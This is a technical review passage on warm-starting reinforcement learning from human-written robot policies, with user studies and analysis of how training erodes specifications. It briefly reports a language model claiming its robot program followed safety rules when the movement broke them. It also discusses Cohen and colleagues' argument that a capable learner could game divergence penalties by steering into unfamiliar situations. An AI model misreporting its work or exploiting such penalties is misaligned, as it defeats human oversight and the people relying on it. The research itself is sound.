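A starting policy can also be too hard to change. Suppose a taxi policy chooses the village with probability $p$ and the city otherwise, and one parameter sets $p$ through a sigmoid. For a single decision, the average policy-gradient update is proportional to:

$$p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{village}} - Q_{\text{city}})$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, and about 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. Even if the city is clearly better, a policy that starts at $p = 0.9999$ initially changes about 2,500 times more slowly than one that starts at $p = 0.5$. If $p$ is exactly 1, the update is zero, so the policy never changes.

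*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that copying recordings can create such a policy by accident. If a driver chooses the city one time in ten, five recordings have a 59% chance of containing no trips there. In that case, a policy that copies the recorded frequencies exactly will give the city a probability of 0. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in some tasks, practice that starts from such a copy cannot recover the missing behaviour.

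One remedy is to make the policy less certain where it has seen little data. In a simple version with two actions, the developer adds 1 to each action's count before calculating the probabilities. If the data contain five trips to the village and none to the city, the city gets a probability of 1/7, or 14%. With 500 trips to the village and still none to the city, the city gets 0.2%. The method for real robots uses a more complex network but follows the same principle. It improved later reinforcement learning in simulation and on real robot arms, without making the starting policy worse.

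A written rule doesn't show how much experience supports it. "If traffic is heavy, go to the village" sounds equally certain whether the person has driven the route for years or is guessing. The developer could ask how confident the person is in each rule, then let the robot explore more where confidence is low.

The smooth tests in a ProLoNet provide some exploration automatically, but they weaken good rules as well as bad ones. Silva and Gombolay add decision nodes, but this does not help by itself because the robot still has to try a better action to discover it. More capacity does not eliminate forgetting either, since Wołczyk and colleagues found it in networks of every size they tested.

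Another common approach is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping several actions probable. Kadkol and Wong include a small one when they copy the program. In SAC, the bonus leads the policy towards:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

The parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of the bonus. If the city is worth 0.9 and the village 0.8, the taxi chooses the city 73% of the time with a $\tau$ of 0.1. With a $\tau$ of 0.01, it chooses the city more than 99.99% of the time, so it almost stops exploring.

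An entropy bonus can cause an early drop in performance if the critic hasn't yet learned which actions are better. When the critic rates every action equally, the bonus makes them all equally likely, whatever the person specified. Wołczyk and colleagues turned the bonus off when they used penalties to preserve the starting policy. A developer who wants to use both the bonus and the penalties would probably need to introduce the bonus gradually, after the critic has learned something useful.

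Too much confidence also limits what the critic can learn. If the robot almost always does the same thing in a given state, the critic learns the value of the state but little about the other actions. Dong and colleagues address this by training several policies on the same behaviour and collecting experience from all of them. The policies differ slightly, so the critic trains on more varied actions, and final performance was 26% better on average than with ordinary critic pretraining. Language models could provide similar variety by writing several programs from one description, though some may be poor.

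## How well people specify behaviour

Researchers, engineers and language models supplied most of the starting policies described so far. To supply one, ordinary users would need to know a workable policy and have an interface that lets them express it. Most experiments test both at once, so a good result may be due as much to the interface as to the people using it.

### Untrained people program two drones

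Silva and Gombolay asked 15 people to write starting rules for two drones that track wildfires. The simulated map measures 500 by 500 squares and has two moving fires. Each drone can fly north, south, east or west. It receives the fires' locations and whether it is the closer drone to each one, but it can't communicate with the other drone. The reward is the negative of the distance between drones and fires, so scores closer to 0 are better.

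The participants were 21 to 29 years old, and most studied computer science. They watched the simulation, talked through a strategy, and then built a decision tree from ready-made checks and actions. Reinforcement learning trained the resulting ProLoNets. The best alternative that Silva and Gombolay tried was a ProLoNet with random starting parameters. These are the median rewards:

| Starting policy | Before training | After training |
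|---|---|---|
| Participants' rules | −23 | −7.9 |
| Random parameters | −87 | −52 |

The typical participant's policy performed better before training than the random policy did after training. The abstract reports improvements of more than 80% before training and more than 60% after it, but these percentages do not follow from the medians, which give about 74% and 85%.

Some participants' policies stayed poor after training. The middle half of the trained policies' scores spanned 29 points. No score can be above 0, so if that figure is right, about a quarter of these policies scored −29 or lower, which is worse than the median before training.

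Experience with robots or strategy games made no measurable difference to how useful a participant's policy was. But with only 15 participants, such a difference could easily go undetected, and results from computer science students are weak evidence of how well people who have never programmed would do.

The designers had also done much of the work of specifying the behaviour. They had reduced the map to six numbers and turned these into checks such as "If Fire 1 is to my west". A participant who saw this check next to the action "move west" had little left to work out except which drone should follow which fire. The ProLoNet with random parameters did not use these checks, so part of the participants' lead over it came from the designers. Silva and Gombolay could have measured the designers' contribution by including trees assembled at random from the same checks.

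### What people get wrong

Silva and Gombolay published excerpts from what participants said, which give some idea of the mistakes people make.

Before using the interface, one participant wanted a drone to fly in one direction, see whether the fire was getting closer, and then turn north-west or north-east. The drones cannot fly diagonally, and a ProLoNet has no memory of how far away the fire was a moment ago. Another participant said "go to the first fire", which is a goal rather than one of the four directions a drone can fly in. The interface prevented both problems by offering only checks and actions that the drones could use.

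The interface could not prevent people from combining conditions and actions badly. After using it, one participant said to move east if the target was to the west. This may have been a slip of the tongue, but the participant said it for both fires. If the tree contained the same mistake, it would be a consistent error of the kind that Silva and Gombolay's tests with random sign changes did not cover.

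People can also overlook cases or handle them poorly. For when one drone is closer to both fires, one participant's rules sent that drone to the first fire and the farther drone to the second, which covers both. Another participant's rules sent the farther drone north, wherever the fires were.

The order of the checks can also cause problems. The participant who sent the spare drone north also had each drone check whether its fire was to the south, then to the north, and only then to the east or west. An ordinary decision tree with these rules would ignore how far east a fire was unless the drone had exactly the same north-south position as the fire. This is less serious in a ProLoNet because its tests are smooth. When the north-south positions are nearly the same, the first two checks are uncertain, so the drone will sometimes move east or west.

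Contradictions are more likely when people write separate rules instead of a tree. "If traffic is heavy, go to the village" conflicts with "if the wait in the village is long, go to the city" whenever both conditions hold. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) notes that even experienced programmers find sets of independent if-then rules hard to write and reason about. It suggests grouping related rules and using priorities to settle conflicts.

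Single rules seem much easier to specify. In *When Children Program Intelligent Environments* (2021), children aged 7 to 12 had little trouble forming if-then rules after an introductory level. The problems they had came from how the game represented rules as blocks.

Wording can still make a simple rule ambiguous. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a small study in Italian, suggests that people's understanding of a rule depends on how its condition is phrased, including whether it describes an event or a lasting state. For example, if traffic is already heavy when the taxi starts work, the condition "while traffic is heavy" (a state) applies, but "when traffic becomes heavy" (an event) does not.

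People probably often choose the wrong thresholds too, but the wildfire study cannot show how often, because checks such as "to my west" involve no number. Reinforcement learning can correct some of these errors. If a taxi owner defines heavy traffic as more than 50 cars and the best threshold is 30, training can gradually lower the number. As with any smooth test, this works only if the taxi often meets traffic close to the current threshold. Training cannot correct a rule that depends on something the robot cannot sense.

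### Editing a tree after training

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual order in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They first used reinforcement learning to produce a decision tree, which people then edited.

The tree controlled a partner in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players have 200 steps to cook and serve as many soups as possible. In one kitchen, a barrier forces the players to pass things to each other. In the other, they can work separately, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more and are easier to cook if the players pass ingredients across a counter.

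The tree's checks use 13 yes-or-no facts, such as what each player is holding, and its actions are whole steps like "get an onion". Paleja and colleagues trained a tree with 256 leaves, then removed branches that no situation could reach, which left only two leaves for the first kitchen and three for the second. In the editor, people could change any check or action, adjust the probabilities, and expand the tree to 16 leaves, with no time limit.

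Fifty people took part, ten with each of five partners:

| Partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | The person saw the tree and could change it |
| Self-adjusting tree | The partner trained for up to five minutes with a model of the person's play, and the person saw the resulting tree |
| Visible tree | The person saw the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | The person did not see the tree, which never changed |
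| Neural network | The person saw no policy, and the network never changed |

Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people whose partner had a fixed tree. Scores also rose significantly over the four rounds with the editable and self-adjusting trees, but not with the fixed ones, so practice alone probably does not explain the improvement.

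Editing brought no significant benefit in the kitchen with the barrier. Scores there fell after the first round and recovered somewhat by the last. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the teams were still working out how to cooperate, and that more rounds might have helped.

Seeing the tree without being able to edit it brought no measurable gain in either kitchen. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment in the building game Minecraft, where seeing a partner's decision tree helped people understand it but did not make novices faster.

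The neural network was the best partner overall, although its lead over the editable tree was not significant in the second kitchen. It also started with a better policy. When each trained policy played with a simulated partner, the network scored 403 and the tree 315 in the first kitchen, and 295 and 171 in the second. People with an editable tree therefore had to make up a large deficit before editing could give them an advantage. The experiment doesn't show how they would have done with a tree as good as the network.

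The researchers wrote a simple cooperative strategy by hand, and it beat both trained policies. It scored 408 in the second kitchen when both players followed it. A hand-written strategy in which each player worked alone scored 306, close to the network's 295, so the network may have learned little about cooperation.

No group of participants came close to 408. The comparison is a little unfair, because two copies of a program cooperate perfectly, whereas a person may not play the other half of the strategy. It still suggests that the usual order would have worked better here. The researchers could have started from the written strategy and let reinforcement learning adapt it, but they did not test this.

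The editor suited some people much better than others. Its usability score averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and some participants gave it more than 75 while others gave it less than 35. In the second kitchen, participants familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds and scored higher in the last one. Experience with video games made no significant difference. The participants were 18 to 32 years old and mostly in engineering, so the general public would probably find the editor harder.

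### Instructing a robot through a language model

With a language model, people don't need to build a tree, but they may still have to learn which instructions work. In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) asked 12 people with little or no experience of programming or robotics to instruct a simulated care robot. Everyone used two systems that looked the same. The simpler one used a language model to turn each prompt directly into robot commands. SkillComposer added a second model that checked the commands and could send them back for revision before the robot moved. It also saved recurring sequences of commands as reusable skills.

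| Task | Success: simple system | Success: SkillComposer | Prompts: simple system | Prompts: SkillComposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | 50% | 92% | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Prepare a meal | 92% | 92% | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Feed a person | 75% | 67% | 6.6 | 3.5 |

Participants tended to ask for a whole result, such as swapping a knife and a spoon. With the simple system, they often had to break this into separate instructions for each object. They learned to do this, which helps explain why the simple system caught up in the later tasks. The difference in the feeding task was only one person. That task often needed small corrections at the end, so the simple system's faster responses helped.

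A separate test suggests that the users' wording was not the main problem. Woods and Seifi gave the same fixed prompts to several versions of the system. On multi-step requests, such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, the simple system succeeded 2% of the time. Adding the model that checks commands raised this to 98%. Researchers who tested only the simple system might have concluded that novices cannot instruct robots.

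Automatic checks can also catch problems that a novice would not think of. In *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026), 18 people aged 19 to 68 programmed a robot arm through GPT-4o, a now-old language model. Half of them could automatically check the simulated movement for collisions, excessive speed, places where the arm could trap a hand, and two other problems. They could then press a button to ask the model for a fix.

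The researchers scored each program out of 10 using the same five checks. People who had the checks scored 6.8 on the easiest task and 6.7 on the next, compared with 5.6 and 5.4 for people without them. On the hardest task, the scores were 5.6 and 3.9, but this difference was not significant. The results show that people used the feedback to remove warnings, but not that the robot did its job better, because the score did not measure whether the robot completed the task.

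Some participants relied on the fixes too much. One admitted pressing the button without examining the new code. Another found that the fixes were mostly about avoiding an object when the arm should have moved above it. A third mostly ignored speed warnings, assuming that the robot would work behind a protective barrier. The checks could not correct that assumption because they covered only the robot's movements and the objects around it.

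Kim and colleagues also tried putting the safety rules in the language model's prompt instead of running separate checks. The model often wrote that its program followed the rules when the resulting movement broke them. A novice who can only read the model's explanation therefore cannot reliably tell whether the program is safe.

### Writing or building?

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) left it to future work to compare describing a policy with building a tree. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The nearest substitute is *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people benefit from being able to edit a plan written by a language model.

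The 35 participants planned kitchen tasks, such as setting a table, for a robot with two arms. GPT-5.1 turned their prompts into plans, which the participants could test in simulation. Everyone used three versions of the interface. One accepted prompts but did not show the plan. Another accepted prompts and showed the plan's main steps. The full version also let people look inside each step, reorder the steps and change details such as where to put a cup.

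People felt more in control with the full version than with prompts alone, and found the robot easier to understand. But they did not complete significantly more of the task or rate the interface as more usable. They reported an average workload of 38 with the full version, compared with 30 when they could see the plan but not edit it. The increase was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. One participant on that task found editing unnecessary because the positions were already correct.

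Participants found uses for each form of input. One said that entering a position was much easier than describing it in words. Others put measurements in their prompts, such as "Move the bowl to the left 3 inches", even when they could have edited the numbers directly. Of the 35 participants, 28 at some point described the whole task at once, and 21 tested parts of it separately before combining them. Six complained that similar prompts produced different plans, but seeing the plan helped people work out what had changed.

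SHRIMP does not show how well people specify policies, because its plans are fixed sequences of steps, and nobody had to decide what the robot should do if a cup was missing. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) describes an interface that produces a tree from a typed description and lets the user edit the tree. However, the tree contains conditions that should hold at the end, so it states a goal. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) points out that specifying the actions by hand is difficult for novices but lets them shape how the robot does a task.

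The best format may also depend on the person. When Tambwekar and colleagues asked people to predict what a simulated car would do, trees generally worked better than text, but people with little computer science experience did better with simplified text. They may also have more trouble building a tree.

A direct test would randomly assign people to write a description or build a tree for the same task, then train both sets of policies with the same reward. It should include people who have never programmed, and let them choose their own thresholds. The researchers could measure the reward before and after training, and ask participants whether the robot did what they had in mind. They could also let the language model ask about missing cases, such as what a drone should do when the other one is closer to both fires. A tree editor shows a missing case as an empty branch, but a person writing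 a paragraph may never think of it.

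## Whether the trained robot still follows the specification

The worry that training will undo part of a specification rests on a short argument:

1. After the warm start, the training objective contains only the reward.
2. Training keeps whatever changes raise the reward.
3. Training can therefore remove any part of the specification that the reward does not count.

Suppose a driver writes, "If the car ahead is within 40 metres, slow down; otherwise keep your speed," because small gaps frighten the passengers. The reward depends only on speed and crashes, as in Tambwekar and colleagues' highway task, so it doesn't account for the passengers' fear.

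A soft check makes the car slow down with probability $p = \sigma(c - g)$, where $g$ is the gap and $c$ is the threshold, both in tens of metres. At 40 metres, $p$ is 0.5. Say that slowing down there earns 0.8 on average, and keeping speed earns 0.9. With a step size of 1, the average policy-gradient update to the threshold is:

$$\Delta c = p(1-p)(0.8 - 0.9) = -0.025$$

This lowers the threshold by 25 centimetres. If the car keeps meeting traffic right at its current threshold, and the difference in reward stays the same, 100 updates will shrink the gap from 40 metres to 15. Crashes reduce the reward, so training will preserve some gap, but it settles on the one that best balances speed against crashes, regardless of what the driver asked for.

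The first premise is true of the basic procedure, though developers can change the objective. The second premise needs qualifying, because training can keep only the changes that the robot has tried. If a car never keeps its speed at a distance of 30 metres, it never learns that doing so earns more reward, so an overconfident policy may preserve a preference by accident.

Whether training weakens an instruction depends partly on how following it affects the reward. Keeping a wide gap lowers the reward, so training tends to narrow it. Choosing the left of two equally fast lanes doesn't lower the reward, so training doesn't steadily push the robot away from that choice, although noise and changes to shared parameters may still weaken the preference.

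An instruction can also be useful in the real world but have little effect on reward in the simulator. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained randomly initialised trees to fly drones above simulated wildfires. The best tree never flew the drones south or east, because the simulated fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west. If a firefighter had specified "if the fire is to the south, fly south", training might have spoiled that rule with little loss of reward, even though the drones would need it as soon as a real fire spread the other way.

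How often this happens with people's specifications is unknown. Tambwekar and colleagues report rewards before and after training, but not how often the trained car still did what the participant had described.

### Small steps, early stopping and a fixed tree

Algorithms such as PPO limit how far each update can change the policy, but they don't limit the total change. Each of the 100 updates in the example is tiny, but together they remove more than half the gap.

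Early stopping works better. If the developer stops after 20 updates, the gap is still 35 metres. But stopping early also gives up improvements elsewhere in the policy. The reward rises throughout training, so it does not show when to stop, and the developer would have to track the gap itself. The developer also cannot count on gradual change. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found capability thresholds at which a learner's behaviour shifts abruptly and the true reward (the outcome the designers wanted) falls sharply.

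Keeping a decision tree's structure fixed during training does not guarantee that the robot still follows the specification. Training still adjusts every threshold, feature weight and leaf, so a leaf that began as "slow down" can end as "keep your speed".

Developers can freeze the gap check and its leaves, which preserves the rule exactly. They must also freeze every check above it, because those checks determine how often the car reaches the rule, so it is simplest to put such a rule at the top of the tree. However, training can't improve a frozen rule. A looser option is to limit a residual policy's corrections, which bounds how far each command can move from the specified one.

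### Clumsy instructions and real preferences

Not every departure from the specification is a failure, since training is meant to improve it.

Two drivers might both write the 40-metre rule for different reasons. One wants to arrive quickly and believes that 40 metres is the smallest safe gap. This driver should welcome a change to 25 metres if that is just as safe. The other has nervous passengers and wants 40 metres even if the trip takes longer, so the same change would override this driver's preference.

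The two drivers have supplied identical trees, and the reward is the same. Given the same experience, any algorithm that uses only the tree and the reward will make the same updates for both drivers, so it must fail at least one of them. More training data or a better algorithm cannot fix this, because neither the tree nor the reward includes a driver's reason for the rule.

The developer could ask people for their reasons. An interface might let them mark each rule as a suggestion or a requirement, or show them the rules that training changed and let them accept or reject the changes. A language model that turns the description into a policy could also prompt them for reasons, since people often give reasons in ordinary language that a tree cannot record.

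### Why people struggle to put preferences in the reward

The obvious remedy is to add the preference to the reward, but even specialists find this difficult. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a very small task. An agent moves around a grid for 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Participants chose one reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

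Fifty-three percent of participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners. A reward can therefore look correct in an easy situation and fail in a harder one.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step, even though the rewards sound reasonable. In the smaller grid, where the food can be nine steps away, a fairly lucky trip would earn 0.3 on each of nine steps to the food, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of nine steps back, hungry and thirsty. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13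 per step.

Booth and colleagues traced most such errors to people judging how good each situation was on its own. While designing their rewards, 83% of participants did this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The driver could make the same mistake by awarding points for every step with a wide gap. The car might then follow a slow lorry indefinitely, because overtaking would mean closing the gap for a while.

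Specialists also usually design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications. The eight research teams that described their design process had all adjusted the reward by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Only one of the ten publications fully described the reward and the related settings, so readers of the other nine could not tell exactly what the car was rewarded for.

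A reward tuned this way may suit only one algorithm. In the hunger task, one participant tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm, but then submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. A reward that works for an ordinary network may need rechecking when training starts from a specified policy.

Developers can look for such problems before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences among patterns of behaviour. The nervous passengers' driver, for example, could compare a slower trip with wide gaps and a faster trip with small ones. If the driver prefers the slower trip but the reward favours the faster one, the developer knows that the trained robot may not follow the driver's preference. The measure depends on the person's answers, which may not reflect what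 they want.

Another approach is to take the reward less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In new situations, the robot considers several objectives that fit this evidence and plans cautiously. A specification could serve as further evidence. A reward for speed together with a rule for wide gaps suggests that the driver cares about more than speed, but not how much speed they would give up.

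### Turning the trained network back into a tree

People can also check the policy by reading it after training. Tambwekar and colleagues turn the trained differentiable decision tree into an ordinary one as follows:

1. Make every soft check completely sharp, by letting $\alpha$ grow towards infinity, so that each check gives a definite yes or no.
2. In each check, find the feature with the largest weight. Set its weight to 1 and all the others to 0.
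3. Divide the threshold by that feature's old weight, so that it applies to the raw feature.
4. In each leaf, keep only the action with the largest weight.

The second step can change the policy. Suppose training has produced the check:

$$0.6a + 0.5b > 0$$

The variable $a$ has the largest weight, so the readable version is $a > 0$. When $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is −0.3, the original sum is 0.06 − 0.15 = −0.09, so the trained check leans towards no, but the readable tree takes the yes branch because 0.1 is greater than 0.

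If $a$ and $b$ are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on 0, the two checks disagree 22% of the time. The weights 0.6 and 0.5 come from Tambwekar and colleagues' worked example, in which $a$ is 0.4 and the checks agree.

The feature with the largest weight is not necessarily the most influential, because weights depend on units. In cart pole, suppose the pole's angle has a weight of 0.6 and a velocity has a weight of 0.5. The angle stays within about 0.2 radians, so it contributes at most 0.12, while a velocity of 1 contributes 0.5. Discretisation would still keep the angle and discard the velocity. The published formula also compares signed weights rather than their absolute values, so it would select 0.2 over −0.9.

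Tambwekar and colleagues cite Silva and colleagues for the statement that discretisation is possible without sacrificing the policy's quality. The earlier results support this for cart pole and come close for wildfire tracking, but not for the other two tasks. They also cover rule lists, which are trees where every "yes" leads straight to an action. The table gives average rewards:

| Task | Neural network | Trained soft tree | Readable tree | Trained soft rule list | Readable rule list |
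|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
| Zerglings | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

In lunar lander, discretisation turned a policy that usually did well into one that did badly, so anyone reading the discretised tree would have been studying a different policy from the one that learned to land. Discretisation still did better in every task than fitting a new tree to recordings of the best policy, which scored −280.9 in lunar lander.

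The readable tree and the trained policy could earn equal rewards and still act differently in the situations the driver cares about. A better test is to run the trained policy and count how often the readable tree would choose the same action. The developer can also check directly whether the car still follows the driver's preference by measuring, before and after training, how much time it spends within 40 metres of the car ahead.

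### Keeping the policy readable throughout training

Discretisation errors disappear if the readable tree is also the policy that controls the robot. Paleja and colleagues trained the editable game partner in their cooking study this way. Each check in the tree tests one feature and gives a definite yes or no while the partner acts. When the algorithm calculates an update, it treats the check as smooth so that it can compute a gradient.

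The leaves still contain probabilities, because trees with a single fixed action in each leaf performed worse after training. A penalty during training favours leaves that put most of their probability on a few actions. Pruning the tree afterwards does not change its behaviour.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids smooth checks. It repeatedly uses standard tree-building techniques to improve an ordinary tree according to a gradient-based objective. In 4 of 17 environments, one of the tree-based methods it tested did better than the neural networks. Readable policies therefore need not perform badly, though the networks did as well or better in most of the environments.

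Both methods provide a tree in which a driver who reads it correctly can see that the 40-metre rule has become a 15-metre rule, but neither method makes training follow the specification.

### Can people use what they read?

Tambwekar and colleagues tested this with 231 people recruited online. Each participant watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway, then saw four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next actions. They answered the same questions again with the car's policy in front of them, shown as a decision tree, a plain text description, a simplified text with a better layout, or a program. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) also reports this experiment.

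The researchers combined accuracy with confidence:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was very confident (0.8) in a wrong answer and then equally confident in the right one gains 1.6 points on that question.

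The tree helped people predict the car significantly better than either text, with an estimated advantage of about 1.3 correct answers out of four over the simplified text and 1.1 over the plain text. Yet people rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree. They also found the program harder to use than any other format. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

Programming experience changed the results, and only 46 participants had any experience of computer science. The researchers say that people with little experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree, but the estimates fit a weaker claim, that low experience reduced the tree's advantage by about 1.0 correct answers. If the estimated advantage of 1.3 applies to experienced participants, as the standard errors suggest, the others still did better with the tree, but only by about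 a quarter of a question.

The format people like best may therefore not help them most, at least if they have some technical experience. Some participants found their explanation worse than having none. One wrote that the program made them "second guess" their choice, and another called it "functionally useless".

The same policy drove the car in all the introductory videos, but half ended in a crash and half at a finish line. People who saw the crash liked the system less but predicted the car's actions just as well.

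The later publication of the study, *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), reports that the tree people read came from the 200 highway policies that people had written for the translation dataset. It was a full tree of the largest size in that dataset, and it matched the car's policy exactly. The study therefore shows how well people can use a correct explanation, not whether they can detect a discretisation error or an instruction that training has removed. If the tree had been as misleading as the one for lunar lander, people who read it carefully would have confidently predicted the wrong actions.

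A more relevant test would show people their own specification next to the trained tree and ask which instructions had changed. The developer may also need to offer several explanation formats. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) found significant differences between explanation types overall, but some participants strongly preferred types that the group as a whole did not.

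### Penalties for leaving the specification

Reading can reveal a lost instruction, but only after training. To keep the specification in force during training, the developer can subtract a penalty for moving away from it, much like the one that helped the NetHack player:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{spec}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\Bigr]$$

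The second term is the divergence from the specified policy, weighted by $\beta$. The first premise of the argument is now false, because the objective also contains the specification.

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{spec}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\bigl(r(s,a)/\beta\bigr)$$

Suppose that, at a gap of 30 metres, the specified policy slows down with probability 0.9. Slowing down earns a reward of 0.8, and keeping speed earns 0.9. The trained car slows down 89% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 77% when $\beta$ is 0.1, and only 6% when $\beta$ is 0.02. The car still usually slows down, as specified, if $\beta$ is large compared with the difference in reward between the two actions.

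Like the NetHack penalty, this penalty preserves mistakes. A developer who has asked about the reasons for the specified behaviour could use a large $\beta$ in situations where requirements apply and a small one elsewhere.

An ordinary decision tree gives every action but one a probability of 0, so the penalty for any departure is infinite. To allow improvement, the developer must give the other actions some probability. If each gets 1%, choosing one of them with certainty adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6, to the divergence. Four such choices in a 1,000-step drive add up to 18.4, an average of less than 0.02 per step. A developer who watches only the average could easily miss these choices, even if each one is dangerous tailgating.

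Hu and Sadigh used a penalty of this kind in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023). A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into probabilities for the available actions. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward while staying close to those probabilities. They tested the method in a small game and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints.

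The trained partners followed their instructions, and people played better with a partner when they knew its instruction. Hanabi suits the method because players can do well under several conventions for giving hints. Following an instruction that selects one of them lowers the reward only slightly, so the penalty only has to outweigh a small loss. The wide gap is a harder case because keeping it lowers the car's reward on every trip.

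### When the penalty stops working

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen and colleagues identify a deeper limit of penalties for departing from a model that has learned to predict a trusted policy, such as a person's behaviour. In familiar situations, the model predicts the person's actions with confidence, so unusual actions incur a large penalty. In unfamiliar situations, it spreads probability over many possible behaviours, and simple ones in particular keep a fair share. The penalty for those simple behaviours is then small, even if the person would never choose them.

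A capable learner could exploit this by bringing about an unfamiliar situation, for a modest one-off penalty, and then doing something simple that earns a high reward. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised predictor. They say that systems in 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the problem could matter in practice.

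The result applies more naturally to a penalty based on predictions than to one based on a fixed tree or program. The predictions can come from a network that has learned to copy recordings of a person, or from a language model's probabilities, as in Hu and Sadigh's method. A fixed tree or program specifies what to do instead of predicting it, so the result does not apply to it directly. For example, if the driver's tree contains the 40-metre rule, the rule applies on unfamiliar roads too.

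However, a fixed program has a related weakness, because it produces an output in every situation, including those its author never considered. On an icy road, the penalty would keep the car's behaviour close to a rule that the driver wrote with dry roads in mind.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter principle, under which the learner avoids anything the trusted person might not do. The learner would then be more cautious when the model is uncertain, but the proposal is still theoretical.

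### Rewards for how the robot does the task

A penalty keeps the whole policy near its starting point. The developer can instead reward the behaviour the person described and leave everything else free to change. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write such rewards from instructions.

Their method suits robots that divide a long job into subtasks. One policy chooses the next subtask, and another chooses the individual actions within it. Each receives its own reward:

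$$r_H(o^-, s, o) = r_{\text{task}}(s, o) + \tilde r_H(o^-, s, o)$$

$$r_L(s, o, a) = r_{\text{progress}}(s, o, a) + \tilde r_L(s, o, a)$$

Here $o$ is the current subtask and $o^-$ is the previous one. The term $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards the job itself, and $r_{\text{progress}}$ rewards progress on the current subtask. The language model writes the terms marked with a tilde, which reward the robot for working in the way the person asked.

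A single reward $r(s,a)$ cannot always express such instructions. Suppose the driver says, "Leave a wide gap when following a car, but move closer when you are about to overtake." The car may accelerate at a gap of 20 metres in both cases, so the state and action can be the same, but it should lose points only when following. The reward $\tilde r_L$ can distinguish the two cases because it also depends on the subtask. The reward $\tilde r_H$ can express an instruction about order, such as charging the taxi after a delivery and before the next pick-up. Qian and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can express more than a single reward can.

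Robots trained with separate rewards for the task and for behaviour reportedly completed their tasks and followed the instructions better than those trained with a single reward. Separating the rewards also means that a specialist can write the task reward once, and the language model only has to write new behaviour rewards when somebody wants the job done differently.

The size of the added reward still matters. In the first example, keeping speed earns 0.1 more than slowing down. If the behaviour reward adds 0.05 for slowing down, training will still remove the 40-metre rule, but more slowly. If it adds 0.2, training will keep the rule, but the car may brake hard whenever another driver pulls in ahead. Unless someone asks the driver how much speed they would give up, the language model has to choose this number without that information.
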